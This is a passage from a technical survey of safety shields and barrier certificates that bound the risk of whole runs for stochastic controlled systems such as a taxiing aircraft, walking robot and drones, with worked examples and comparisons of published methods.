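3. During the run, keep track of every belief that fits these intervals and the history so far. A belief assigns a probability to each possible true state.
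4. Admit an action only if, under every one of these beliefs, it is acceptable with probability at least $\beta$.

Suppose there are two possible states, and the probability of state 1 is between 40% and 60%. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 70–90% in state 1 and 20–40% in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability of state 1 is now

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54,$$

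and the highest is about 0.87. If an action is acceptable only in state 1, a shield with $\beta$ = 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate 73% and admit it.

The guarantee for a run follows from the chain rule. After any safe history, the admitted action is acceptable with probability at least $\beta$, and an acceptable action keeps the state safe with probability at least $\gamma$. The probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is therefore at least

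$$(\beta\gamma)^H.$$

This holds with a chosen confidence over the labelled data. With $\beta$ = 0.95, $\gamma$ = 1 and $H$ = 20, the bound is about 36%, and over 100 steps it falls to 0.6%. To guarantee a 99% chance of staying safe for 20 steps, $\beta$ would have to be about 99.95%.

### Results on the taxiing model

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on the TaxiNet model of a taxiing airplane in 20-step runs. When a shield blocked the controller's choice, it substituted a random allowed action. If it blocked every action, the run counted as stuck. The table shows each shield's results at the setting where it had the fewest failures.

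| What the shield tracks | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beliefs that fit the intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| A sample of those beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| One belief, from the measured error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| The network's latest output only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Which states are possible, without probabilities | 9% | 91% | 0% |

For these runs, the simulation drew the network's error rates at random from the intervals. When Scarbro and Mangal instead searched for error rates that caused many failures, the full interval shield failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 34.5%. The single-belief shield failed in 37.5% and got stuck in 14%.

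The interval shield's advantage is uncertain because each figure comes from 200 runs, and the same runs determined which threshold to report. In a further test with intervals of different widths, the two shields' lowest failure rates were close, at 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield, which almost never got stuck. The single-belief shield is also better at finishing runs, and with a threshold of 0.90 in the first test, it completed 63% of them safely.

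Scarbro and Mangal also tried a conformal shield on a simulated version of the taxiing task. The shield blocks any action that would be unsafe in any state in the prediction set. At the highest confidence level, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. At the lowest, 75% failed and none got stuck.

They then compared the interval shield's guarantee with the share of runs that had no violation:

| $\beta$ | Guaranteed | Observed |
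|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 66.0% |

The guarantee was valid but far below the observed safety rate, because it assumes the largest permitted risk at every step. With a shield threshold of $\beta$ = 0.95, 34% of runs still ended in a violation within 20 steps. That corresponds to a constant risk of about 2% per step, while the theorem allows 5%.

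The observed figures count stuck runs as free of violations. At $\beta$ = 0.95, only 39.5% of runs completed all 20 steps safely. The theorem assumes that the shield always allows at least one action, so a real system needs a safe response for when the shield blocks every action. Stopping is usually possible for a taxiing airplane but not for one in flight.

### Fixed and changing error rates

An interval for an error rate can mean that the rate is fixed but unknown, or that it may change from step to step within the interval. Changing rates allow a wider range of beliefs, so a shield that guards against them has to be more restrictive.

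In another version of the two-state example, each state has a 50% chance at the start and the state never changes. The network first gives the output that is more likely in state 1, then the other output. The probability of state 1 is now between 27% and 57% if the error rates are fixed, and between 18% and 69% if they can change between the two frames. The second range is wider because changing rates can make each output more likely in the frame where it appears, whereas a fixed rate that makes one output more likely in a given state must make the other less likely.

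Scarbro and Mangal's shield guards against changing error rates, so its guarantee can still hold if the light changes during the run. The error probabilities given the history must stay inside the intervals, as with the interval models of the closed loop. The labelled images can't confirm that they do under new conditions.

To measure the shield's extra caution, Scarbro and Mangal compared its worst-case probability that an action is acceptable with the lowest probability among sampled beliefs. The shield's probability was 6.3 percentage points lower on average when the samples used fixed error rates and 4.8 points lower when they used changing ones. This suggests that about a quarter of the gap comes from guarding against changing rates and the rest from approximating the set of beliefs. The estimate is rough because sampling can miss the most extreme beliefs. Every test run used fixed error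 rates, so the experiments don't show how well the shield works when the rates change.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues propose two shields that keep a running total of risk. The *optimistic* shield adds up how much riskier the run's actions have been than the safest ones. In the three-state example, the safest run has a 10% risk and the limit is 20%, so the shield allows 10 percentage points of added risk. A risky action in the first state adds 9 points. Another in the second state would add 8.1, because the run reaches that state only 90% of the time. The shield blocks the second action because the total would be 17.1 points.

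The *pessimistic* shield starts from the risk of the riskiest possible run, 27.1%, and blocks risky actions until that figure has fallen by at least 7.1 percentage points. It therefore blocks the risky action in the first state. The cautious action there lowers the figure by 8.1 points, so the shield allows the risky action in the second state.

Both shields work less well when a run can branch. Suppose the episode limit is a 1% chance of a crash, and a car is equally likely to end up on any of 100 roads, each with an available action that is certain to cause a crash. The optimistic shield allows that action on every road, because a crash on any one road adds only one percentage point to the episode's risk. A controller that always takes the action is then certain to crash. The pessimistic shield blocks the action on every road, even for a controller that would take it on only one road and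 so stay within the limit.

No shield of this kind can avoid both problems on these two roads. A controller that crashes only on the first road meets the limit, and so does one that crashes only on the second. A shield that never interferes with either must allow crashes on both roads. It then can't stop a controller that crashes on both and has a 2% risk, because each run takes only one road. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there is a system for which no shield can both hold every controller to the limit and never interfere with controllers that already meet it. The pessimistic shield provides the first guarantee and the optimistic shield provides the second. If the limit is zero, a shield can provide both.

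A safe shield has to block some acceptable controllers, so Heck and colleagues tailor each shield to what a particular controller tends to do. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add choices from the controller's logs one at a time. They keep an addition only if the riskiest controller the shield would then allow still meets the limit. They can also update the shield from experience while it is in use, but only at the end of an episode. An update during a run could allow the crash on whichever road the car happened to take.

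In a simulated drone delivery task with a 20% limit on risk, the controller had a 24% risk without a shield. A shield with a threshold on each action admitted every action and left the risk at 24%. A shield built from logs reduced the risk to 20% and admitted 66% of actions. A shield that allowed no avoidable risk admitted 21%. In a larger drone task, however, the threshold shield met the 20% limit and admitted 92% of actions, while the shield built from logs admitted 74%. A threshold on each action can therefore work well, but an engineer has to calculate the risk of whole runs to know whether it does.

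### Risk allowances

The 100-road problem arises because the controller never has to commit to what it would do on the other roads. The shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in 2025 requires this commitment. It adds a remaining risk allowance to the state, which starts at the episode limit $p$. With each action, the controller also assigns an allowance to every state that could come next, under two rules:

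- The average of the new allowances, weighted by the probability of each next state, can't exceed the current allowance.
- No state can receive less than its lowest achievable risk.

A state in violation has a risk of 100%, so it needs an allowance of 100%. The average allowance never rises above $p$, so the probability of reaching such a state is at most $p$. In the road example, the controller can assign an allowance of 100% to one road and zero to the rest, or 1% to each, but it can't assign 100% to two roads.

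If the lowest achievable risks are known exactly, the best controller under this shield is also the best of all controllers that meet the limit. The impossibility result doesn't apply, because the controller gives this shield information about branches that the run never takes. But the controller has to learn to distribute allowances as well as to act.

A simpler method fixes an allowance $\epsilon_t$ for each step in advance. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train a fallback controller only for safety. Their shield admits an action at step $t$ if taking it and then switching to the fallback has a risk below $\epsilon_t$. The allowances add up to at most $\epsilon$. They can all be $\epsilon/T$, or they can shrink over an unlimited run:

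$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}, \quad t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

With this formula, the allowance at the 100th step is 10,000 times smaller than at the first, so the shield becomes very strict later in the run.

Under the paper's theorem, the episode risk is at most $\epsilon$ if the fallback's risk at the start is below $\epsilon$. Those conditions seem too weak. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 10% over ten steps, so each step's allowance is 1%, and the fallback has a 9% risk at the first step and none afterwards. The shield uses the fallback at the first step, then can admit an action with a risk of almost 1% at each of the other nine, for a total risk of about 17%. In general, the conditions limit the risk only to about $2\epsilon$. The limit of $\epsilon$ does hold if the fallback's starting risk and the step allowances add up to at most $\epsilon$.

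Goodall and Belardinelli compared their method with the 2025 shield on four small tasks. Their method earned more reward on all four, such as 26.3 against 19.0 on one grid task. They attribute the difference to the 2025 shield's larger set of choices, which makes training harder. Both methods had measured safety close to or above the required level.

Both shields require information about how the system's safety depends on its actions, although Goodall and Belardinelli also have versions that learn this from data. In the version that learns a model, each step's risk check has some chance of being wrong, and these chances add up over the run.

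Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, use an allowance without a model of the system. Their shield relies on a learned estimate of future costs, such as a charge for each violation. It limits the expected discounted cost to the starting allowance plus

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error in the learned estimate and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of just 0.001 adds 0.2 to the limit. Like other discounted limits, this is also weaker than a limit on the episode. On six simulated robot tasks, the shield mostly kept costs within their limits, even during training.

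### A one-step condition on long-term safety

Wang and colleagues check only the next moment, but they apply the check to a long-term probability. Let $F(s)$ be the probability of staying safe for the next $T$ steps from state $s$, and let the required probability be $1-\epsilon$. Their method works in continuous time. In discrete steps, a rule of this kind could require each action to satisfy

$$E[F(s_{t+1})] - (1-\epsilon) \ge (1-a)\bigl(F(s_t) - (1-\epsilon)\bigr),$$

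where $a$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the controller may use up its safety margin. Suppose the requirement is 99%, $F$ is currently 99.8% and $a$ is 0.1. The expected value of $F$ at the next step must then be at least 99.72%. If every action satisfies the rule and $F$ starts above 99%, its average over all runs never falls below 99%.

Bad luck can still push $F$ below the requirement in a single run, and there may then be no action that satisfies the rule.

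A window that always covers the next $T$ steps doesn't limit the risk of a longer episode. To limit that risk, an engineer can use a window that covers only the time remaining in the episode and set $F$ to zero for any run that has already had a violation. The average of $F$ at the end of the episode is then the survival probability.

The check is fast. For many machines, the effect of a command is proportional to its size, so the condition becomes a linear constraint that standard optimisation software can handle at every step. Most of the computation goes into finding $F$ beforehand. A table for a machine with six state variables, each divided into 100 values, would have a trillion entries, and with a shrinking window each entry needs a separate value for each amount of time remaining.

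### Comparing the filters

| Filter | Limit on the whole run | Permissiveness | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval-belief shield | Survival of at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$ | Often blocks every action when perception is poor | 83 milliseconds per check with 16 states; impractical with 82 |
| Optimistic shield | None in general | Never blocks a controller that meets the limit | A running total; at least 1,500 checks per second |
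| Pessimistic shield | Risk at most the limit | Little better than allowing no avoidable risk, in tests | A running total; at least 1,700 checks per second |
| Shield built from logs | Risk at most the limit | Depends on the logs and their order | At least 1,600 checks per second; up to about 390 MB of memory |
| Allowance in the state | Risk at most $p$ | Allows the best controller that meets the limit | Lowest risk of every state in advance, for over 100,000 states in one test; harder training |
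| Allowance for each step | Risk at most the sum of the allowances plus the fallback's starting risk | Stricter on longer runs | Fallback's risk in advance or learned; one comparison per step |
| Condition on long-term safety | Depends on the window | Can use exact probabilities, which avoids unnecessary caution | Long-term probabilities in advance; a small optimisation per step |

Of the filters that provide a limit on a long run, the interval-belief shield has the weakest, but it is the only filter in the table whose guarantee allows for perception errors. The others need the true state to look up a risk or update an allowance. If a camera misses an obstacle, they may treat a dangerous action as risk-free.

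An engineer could combine the two approaches by giving the interval-belief shield a different threshold $\beta_t$ at each step and requiring the product of all the $\beta_t\gamma$ to stay above a target for the episode. The shield could then be strict on easy stretches and allow more risk on difficult ones. This would probably not be enough on the TaxiNet model, because a 99% target over 20 steps still requires thresholds that average about 99.95%, and the shield already got stuck in more than a quarter of runs with a threshold of 95%.

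## Bounding a whole run with a supermartingale

The risk-allowance shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues designed limits the risk of an episode because the allowance never rises on average. Engineers can use the same principle to prove that an existing controller is safe, without adding a shield. They look for a function of the state that is high wherever the system is unsafe, and show that its expected value does not rise, or rises only slightly, from one step to the next. This single-step check gives a limit on the risk of a whole run.

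### Ville's inequality

A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its current value. One example is a gambler's money when every game is fair or favours the casino. Ville's inequality, a result of the mathematician Jean Ville, limits the chance that such a quantity ever becomes large. If $W_0, W_1, \dots$ is a supermartingale that is never negative, then for any level $\lambda > 0$

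$$P(W_t \ge \lambda \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{E[W_0]}{\lambda}.$$

A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100, no matter how long he plays or how he varies his bets.

The proof supposes that the gambler goes home as soon as he reaches his target:

1. Let $V_t$ equal $W_t$ until $W$ first reaches $\lambda$ or more, and let $V$ keep that value from then on.
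2. The expected value of $V$ never rises, because $V$ either moves like $W$ or stays where it is. So $E[V_T] \le E[W_0]$ for every $T$.
3. If $W$ has reached $\lambda$ by step $T$, then $V_T$ is at least $\lambda$. Otherwise $V_T$ is at least zero. So $E[V_T]$ is at least $\lambda$ times the probability that $W$ has reached $\lambda$ by step $T$.
4. Together, these two inequalities limit that probability to $E[W_0]/\lambda$. This limit does not depend on $T$, so it also holds for a run of unlimited length.

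At any fixed step, the chance that $W_t$ is at least $\lambda$ is at most $E[W_0]/\lambda$. A union bound over 10,000 steps would multiply this limit by 10,000. Ville's inequality gives the same limit, $E[W_0]/\lambda$, on the chance that $W_t$ ever reaches $\lambda$, because each run counts only once, at the first step where $W_t$ reaches $\lambda$.

### Barrier certificates

To apply the inequality to a machine, an engineer needs a function $B$ of the state with three properties:

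- $B(x) \ge 0$ at every state.
- $B(x) \ge 1$ at every unsafe state.
- From every safe state $x$, the expected next value is no higher than the current one: $E[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \le B(x)$.

Suppose the engineer follows each run only until its first violation. Then $B(x_t)$ is a nonnegative supermartingale, and it is at least 1 if a violation occurs. Ville's inequality with $\lambda = 1$ gives

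$$P(\text{a violation ever occurs}) \le B(x_0).$$

A function with these properties is called a *barrier certificate*. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas with introducing this use of Ville's inequality in 2007.

Many systems have no useful certificate of this kind. One example is the walking robot described earlier, which stumbles in 1% of steady steps and falls only from a stumble. The expected value of $B$ must not rise from either state. From a steady gait, this means $B$ can't be higher for a stumbling robot than for a steady one. From a stumble, it then means $B$ must be at least 1 in both states, so the certificate only shows that the risk is at most 100%. This bound is correct for an unlimited run, since the robot is certain to fall eventually, but it gives no information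 about the risk over the next 100 steps.

### Allowing the expected value to rise

For runs of limited length, the expected value of $B$ can rise a little. Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012) let it rise by at most a constant $c$ at each step:

$$E[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \le B(x) + c \quad \text{at every safe state } x.$$

A quantity that satisfies this condition is a *c-martingale*. To get a bound for $T$ steps, add the total rise still permitted:

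$$W_t = B(x_t) + c\,(T-t).$$

At each step, the first term rises by at most $c$ on average and the second falls by exactly $c$, so $W$ is a supermartingale until step $T$. It starts at $B(x_0) + cT$ and is at least 1 at a violation. By Ville's inequality,

$$P(\text{a violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le B(x_0) + cT.$$

For the walking robot, let $B$ be 0 when the gait is steady, 0.164 during a stumble and 1 after a fall. A steady gait becomes a stumble with probability 1%, so the expected next value of $B$ is 0.01 × 0.164 = 0.00164. A stumble continues with probability 40% and ends in a fall with probability 10%, so the expected next value is 0.4 × 0.164 + 0.1 = 0.1656, a rise of 0.0016. The expected rise per step is therefore at most $c$ = 0.00164, and a robot that starts steady has at most a 100 × 0.00164 = 16.4% risk of falling within 100 steps. The exact risk is 14.9%.

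The certificate gives a much tighter bound than the robot's 10% hazard limit, which only caps the risk over 100 steps at 99.997%. But the certificate's bound grows linearly and reaches 100% after about 610 steps, when over a third of robots are still walking.

Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, use a more flexible condition that goes back to Kushner's work in the 1960s:

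$$E[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \le a\,B(x) + c,$$

where $a$ is at most 1. If $a + c \le 1$, the bound on survival is geometric. Call $1-B$ the safety margin, and suppose that $B$ is at most 1 on safe states. Since $a \le 1-c$, the expected margin after a step from state $x$ satisfies

$$1 - E[B(x_{t+1})] \ge 1 - a\,B(x) - c \ge (1-c)\bigl(1-B(x)\bigr).$$

So the margin shrinks on average by at most a factor of $1-c$ per step. Now count the margin as zero in every run that has had a violation. This can only raise the average, because $1-B$ is zero or negative at unsafe states. The margin is never above 1, so the share of violation-free runs is at least the average margin:

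$$S(T) \ge \bigl(1-B(x_0)\bigr)(1-c)^T.$$

For the robot, the best $B$ is again about 0.164 for a stumble, which gives a bound of 0.99836$^T$. The bound decays at the exact long-run rate that the largest eigenvalue gave earlier, and the true survival probability is only about 0.3% higher.

### Control barrier functions

The same mathematics can guide a controller while it runs. In Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, the controller uses a function $h$ that is negative at unsafe states, zero or positive at safe ones, and never above some value $M$. At each step, it chooses the command closest to the one it would otherwise give, subject to

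$$E[h(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \ge \alpha\,h(x) + \delta,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $B = 1 - h/M$ turns this into the condition above, with $a = \alpha$ and $c = 1 - \alpha - \delta/M$. If $\delta$ is zero or positive, the bound becomes

$$S(T) \ge \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\left(\alpha + \frac{\delta}{M}\right)^T.$$

If $\delta$ is negative, then $a + c$ is above 1, and the risk is instead at most $a^T B(x_0) + c\,(1 + a + \dots + a^{T-1})$.

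The controller has to work with the average of $h$ over all possible next states, which is not the same as $h$ at the average next state. If the graph of $h$ curves downward, the average of $h$ is lower, so a controller that ignores the noise overestimates its safety. Cosner and colleagues correct for this difference and test the corrected controller on systems including a simulated four-legged robot walking along a narrow path.

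### Two certificates for one system

How much a certificate proves depends heavily on the choice of $B$. Take a system with a single state variable that halves at each step and receives a random push:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The system starts at $x = 0$, and a violation occurs if $|x|$ exceeds 1. No certificate with $c = 0$ can help here, because Gaussian noise eventually pushes the state past any limit.

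The first candidate is $B(x) = x^2$. Its expected next value is $0.25x^2 + 0.01$, so the expected increase is largest at $x = 0$, where it is 0.01. The c-martingale bound on the risk is therefore $0.01\,T$, which reaches 100% at 100 steps. The geometric version, with $a$ = 0.25 and $c$ = 0.01, bounds the risk by $1 - 0.99^T$, which is 63% at 100 steps.

Now try $B(x) = e^{25x^2}/e^{25}$, which is also 1 at the edge of the safe set. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and any $k$ with $2k\sigma^2 < 1$,

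$$E\bigl[e^{k(m+w)^2}\bigr] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2k\sigma^2}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,m^2}{1-2k\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $k$ = 25, $\sigma$ = 0.1 and $m = 0.5x$, the right side is $\sqrt{2}\,e^{12.5x^2}$. The expected rise in $B$ is therefore $(\sqrt{2}\,e^{12.5x^2} - e^{25x^2})/e^{25}$. It is largest at $x = 0$, where it equals $0.414/e^{25}$. Since $e^{25}$ is about 7.2 × 10¹⁰, the risk over $T$ steps is at most

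$$\frac{1 + 0.414\,T}{7.2 \times 10^{10}},$$

or about 6 × 10⁻⁶ for a million steps.

The quadratic certificate gives a loose bound because it rises too early. At $x$ = 0.5, halfway to the edge of the safe set, it is already 0.25, although a violation from there is very unlikely. The exponential certificate is about 7 × 10⁻⁹ at the same point.

Even the exponential certificate gives a bound far above the actual risk. In the long run, $x$ is Gaussian with variance 0.01/(1 − 0.25), or a standard deviation of about 0.115. The chance that $|x|$ exceeds 1 at a given step is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the union bound, the risk over a million steps is at most 5 × 10⁻¹², about a millionth of the certified bound. Replacing 25 with 35 in the certificate lowers its bound to 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is still over 300 times the union bound.

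The union bound does better here only because the exact distribution of $x$ is known at every step. For most nonlinear systems that distribution is not known, and a certificate does not require it.

### The link to dynamic programming

Dynamic programming can compute the exact risk if the model of the system is known. Let $v_t(x)$ be the probability of a violation by step $T$ for a system in state $x$ at step $t$. At unsafe states, $v_t$ is always 1. At safe states, $v_T$ is 0, and at every earlier step

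$$v_t(x) = E[v_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x].$$

Working backwards from step $T$ gives the exact risk $v_0(x_0)$.

Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, show that a certificate overestimates this solution at every step, a connection that Laurenti and Lahijanian had also made. For a c-martingale, the proof works backward from step $T$, where $v_T \le B$ at every state. Suppose that $v_{t+1} \le B + c\,(T-t-1)$ at every state. Averaging over the next state then gives $v_t \le B + c\,(T-t)$ at every safe state. At unsafe states, $v_t$ is 1 and $B$ is at least 1, so the inequality holds there too. Repeating this argument back to $t = 0$ gives the bound $B(x_0) + cT$ again, without using Ville's inequality.

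A certificate replaces the table of exact values, which is impractically large for most machines, with a single formula. But the formula has to satisfy its conditions at every state, including those the system almost never visits, and these rarely visited states can raise the bound for the rest.

### Finding a certificate

An engineer usually chooses the form of $B$, such as a polynomial of degree 4, and has a computer search for the coefficients. The conditions must hold at infinitely many states, so checking sample states can't prove that they hold.

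Sum-of-squares programming solves this problem for polynomials. It uses the fact that a sum of squares can never be negative. For example, take $B(x) = x^4$ in the Gaussian system. Its expected next value is $0.0625x^4 + 0.015x^2 + 0.0003$, so

$$B(x) + 0.00036 - E[B(x_{t+1})] = 0.9375\,(x^2 - 0.008)^2.$$

The right side is never negative, so $c = 0.00036$ is large enough at every state. The resulting bound of $0.00036\,T$ is about 28 times lower than the one from $x^2$.

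Standard optimisation software can search for the coefficients of $B$ and the squares together. Santoyo and his co-authors compute the expected values from the known averages of powers of Gaussian noise. The search works only when the equations for the system's motion are polynomial, and the amount of computation becomes large as the number of state variables grows. For polynomials of degree 6, the main matrix in the calculation has 10 rows for two state variables and 286 rows for ten.

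Neural networks can represent more complicated functions. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, train a network to serve as $B$ and then prove that it meets the conditions. They divide the state space into boxes and bound the network in each box from above and below with two linear functions, which make the conditions easy to check. If the bounds in a box are too loose to show whether a condition holds, they split the box and try again.

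On a polynomial system with two state variables, the network guaranteed a 99.2% chance of safety, compared with 68.1% for the best polynomial certificate. On a car model with non-polynomial equations, the network guaranteed 87.0%, while the sum-of-squares search gave nothing useful. On a linear system, both methods guaranteed more than 99.97%, but the polynomial took minutes and the network took hours.

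Cao and colleagues had less success with neural networks when they looked for certificates that a system will reach a target without a violation on the way. For a model of predator and prey populations, they proved success probabilities of 85% and 90% with polynomials of degree 10 and 12, but their search for a neural certificate failed. This is weak evidence against neural certificates in general, because the networks had at most two layers of eight neurons and the search stopped after ten rounds.

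### How tight recent certificates are

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the state starts at −0.9 and each step multiplies it by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5. The exact risk of leaving the range from −1 to 1 within 50 steps is 23.2%. The best certificate they found, using polynomials of degree 6, shows that the risk is at most 58.9%.

That certificate uses relaxed conditions. Older conditions restrict $a$ and $c$ so that the risk bound stays at or above 1 at unsafe states, however many steps are left. Chen and colleagues show that checking this with all $T$ steps left and with none left is enough, which allows more combinations of $a$ and $c$.

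The relaxation hardly changes the best result, which is 59.0% under the older conditions. It helps mainly when the engineer, who has to fix $a$ before the search, chooses a poor value. With one such value, the older conditions give 74.3% and the relaxed ones give 59.2%.

In their other example, a random walk starts within 0.1 of zero and takes 20 Gaussian steps with standard deviation 0.1. The relaxed conditions don't improve on the best older ones, which bound the risk of leaving the range from −1 to 1 at 19%. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be little to gain where existing bounds are already tight, but the 19% bound isn't tight, because the true risk is below 6%. The chance that such a walk ever crosses a level is at most twice the chance that it ends beyond that level, and applying this to both edges gives the 6% figure.

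*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) replaces one complicated function with several simple ones. One function applies at the start, another after one step, and so on. Only the last has to satisfy the usual condition that its expected value never rises.

They relax that condition further with a technique called k-induction. The last function may rise by up to $c$ on average at a single step, as long as its expected value $k$ steps ahead is no higher than its value now. To see why this still gives a bound, split the run into $k$ interleaved sequences, each containing every $k$-th step. The function is a supermartingale along each sequence, so Ville's inequality applies to each one and the union bound combines them. If a single function $B$ covers the whole run, the total risk is at most

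$$k\,B(x_0) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,c.$$

Their test system halves its state at each step and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05. The state starts between 2 and 2.3, and states between 1.6 and 1.9 are unsafe.

| Certificate | Degree | Guaranteed chance of safety |
|---|---|---|
| One function | 3 | 0.6% |
| One function | 6 | 10.8% |
| One function | 10 | 38.9% |
| Two functions | 3 | 14.1% |
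| Three functions | 3 | 27% |
| Three functions with k-induction, $k$ = 2 | 3 | 39.5% |
| Four functions with k-induction, $k$ = 3 | 3 | 49.5% |

Several cubic functions together give a better guarantee than a single polynomial of degree 10, but all of these guarantees are extremely loose. The system almost always jumps over the unsafe interval in one step. From 2.3, the average next state is 1.15, and landing in the unsafe interval would take a push of nine standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹. After that first step, the state keeps shrinking towards zero. A likely reason for this looseness is that a low-degree polynomial can't drop steeply enough between 1.9, where it must be at least 1, and 2, where it should be close to zero.

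The approach gave much better guarantees on two larger models. For the model with two state variables, Oumer and colleagues found no single-function certificate up to degree 8, but two functions of degree 5 guaranteed an 85.6% chance of safety. For the model with four state variables, they reached 99.97% both with and without k-induction, but the search took 29 minutes with it and 3.5 minutes without it.

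A loose guarantee can mean either that the certificate is poor or that the system is dangerous. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) helps to distinguish the two by reversing the inequalities in Chen and colleagues' conditions. This gives an upper limit on the chance of safety, so the true value must lie between the two limits. For a predator-prey model over 50 steps, a polynomial of degree 12 gave an upper limit of 82.0%, and a million simulated runs gave an estimate of 81.4%. An earlier condition, which requires the function to stay below a fixed value, gave an upper limit of 94.5% at the same degree. These upper limits also depend on the degree, and a polynomial of degree 8 gave a looser 98.9%.

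### When the model of the noise is wrong

A certificate is valid only if the expected values in it are right. If the noise in the Gaussian system has a standard deviation of 0.12 instead of 0.1, the true risk over a million steps is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times the 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ that the certificate with 35 in the exponent appears to guarantee. Recalculating that certificate for the new noise doesn't help, because its expected next value is now infinite. The looser certificate, with 25 in the exponent, still gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ after recalculation. Fitting a certificate closely to the assumed noise therefore makes it more sensitive to errors in that assumption.

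A learned controller that receives the true state causes no special difficulty, because a trained network is a fixed function that the engineer can include in the model of the system. Learned perception is harder because the supermartingale condition involves the expected next value given the whole history, so the engineer needs to know how likely each perception error is after any history. Cosner and colleagues mention perception errors as a source of the uncertainty they want to represent, but their theorem assumes that the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution.

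To see what can go wrong, suppose the state in the Gaussian example halves at each step because a controller measures $x$ and removes half of the measured value. If the measurement is off by $e_t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t - 0.5\,e_t + w_t.$$

Suppose the measurement error has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. If it is drawn independently at each step, it adds to the noise, and an exponential certificate limits the risk over 10,000 steps to about 0.06%. If it is drawn once and stays fixed for the whole run, as it might with a misaligned camera, the true risk is about 0.6%. The error has the same distribution at each step in both cases, but the certificate is valid only when the errors are independent.

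An engineer can sometimes repair the certificate by including the last frame's error in the state. $B$ can then be higher after a miss, just as it is higher for a stumbling robot. If the chance of a miss is uncertain but stays within a known interval whatever the history, the engineer can compute the expected value of $B$ at both ends and use the larger.

If the error has a hard limit, a risk bound can hold for any pattern of errors within that limit. Suppose the measurement in the example is never off by more than 0.2. In the worst case, the error always pushes the state away from zero. The certificate with 25 in the exponent then has $c$ of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which limits the risk over 10,000 steps to about 0.002%.

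For a large perception network, trajectory-level conformal prediction can show that such an error limit holds with high probability over a whole run. If all 10,000 errors stay within 0.2 with probability at least 99% under the controller in use, the total risk is at most 1% from the perception guarantee plus 0.002% from the certificate. A better certificate would therefore barely lower this bound.

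## When safety over an unlimited horizon is possible

If every safe state carries some lasting risk, a violation is certain eventually. On a bounded safe set, a system can stay safe forever only if that set contains a smaller set that the system never leaves.

### When survival falls to zero

Suppose that from every safe state, the chance of a violation within the next $m$ steps is at least some fixed $q$ above zero. Divide the run into blocks of $m$ steps. After any violation-free history, the next block contains a violation with probability at least $q$, so by the chain rule

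$$S(km) \le (1-q)^k,$$

which goes to zero as the number of blocks $k$ grows.

The walking robot that falls only from a stumble meets this condition with $m = 2$. From a steady gait, it has a 0.1% chance of stumbling and then falling within two steps, and the risk is higher from a stumble. Its chance of still walking after $2k$ steps is therefore at most $0.999^k$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows. A valid certificate gives a lower bound on the chance of survival, so over an unlimited horizon that bound can only be zero.

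Unbounded noise usually has the same effect on a bounded safe set. In the system $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a violation when $|x|$ exceeds 1, the safest state is the centre. Even there, noise of more than ten standard deviations causes a violation. This has probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, so the condition holds with $m$ = 1. Mathiesen and colleagues call the unlimited-horizon result trivial for such noise, so they certify runs of limited length.

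A violation that is certain to happen eventually can still take a very long time. In the long run, this system violates its limit on about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of steps, so at ten steps per second, the mean time to a violation is more than 600 million years.

Gaussian noise does not always make a violation certain. Suppose a drone in gusty wind flies steadily away from the only building it could hit. A collision becomes less likely with every step, so the sum of the hazards can be finite, which leaves a positive chance of never colliding. The drone's safe set is unbounded, and no single $q$ applies throughout it.

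### The invariant-set theorem

A recent theorem settles when lasting safety is possible on a bounded safe set. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, assume the following:

- The next state is a continuous function of the current state and a random disturbance.
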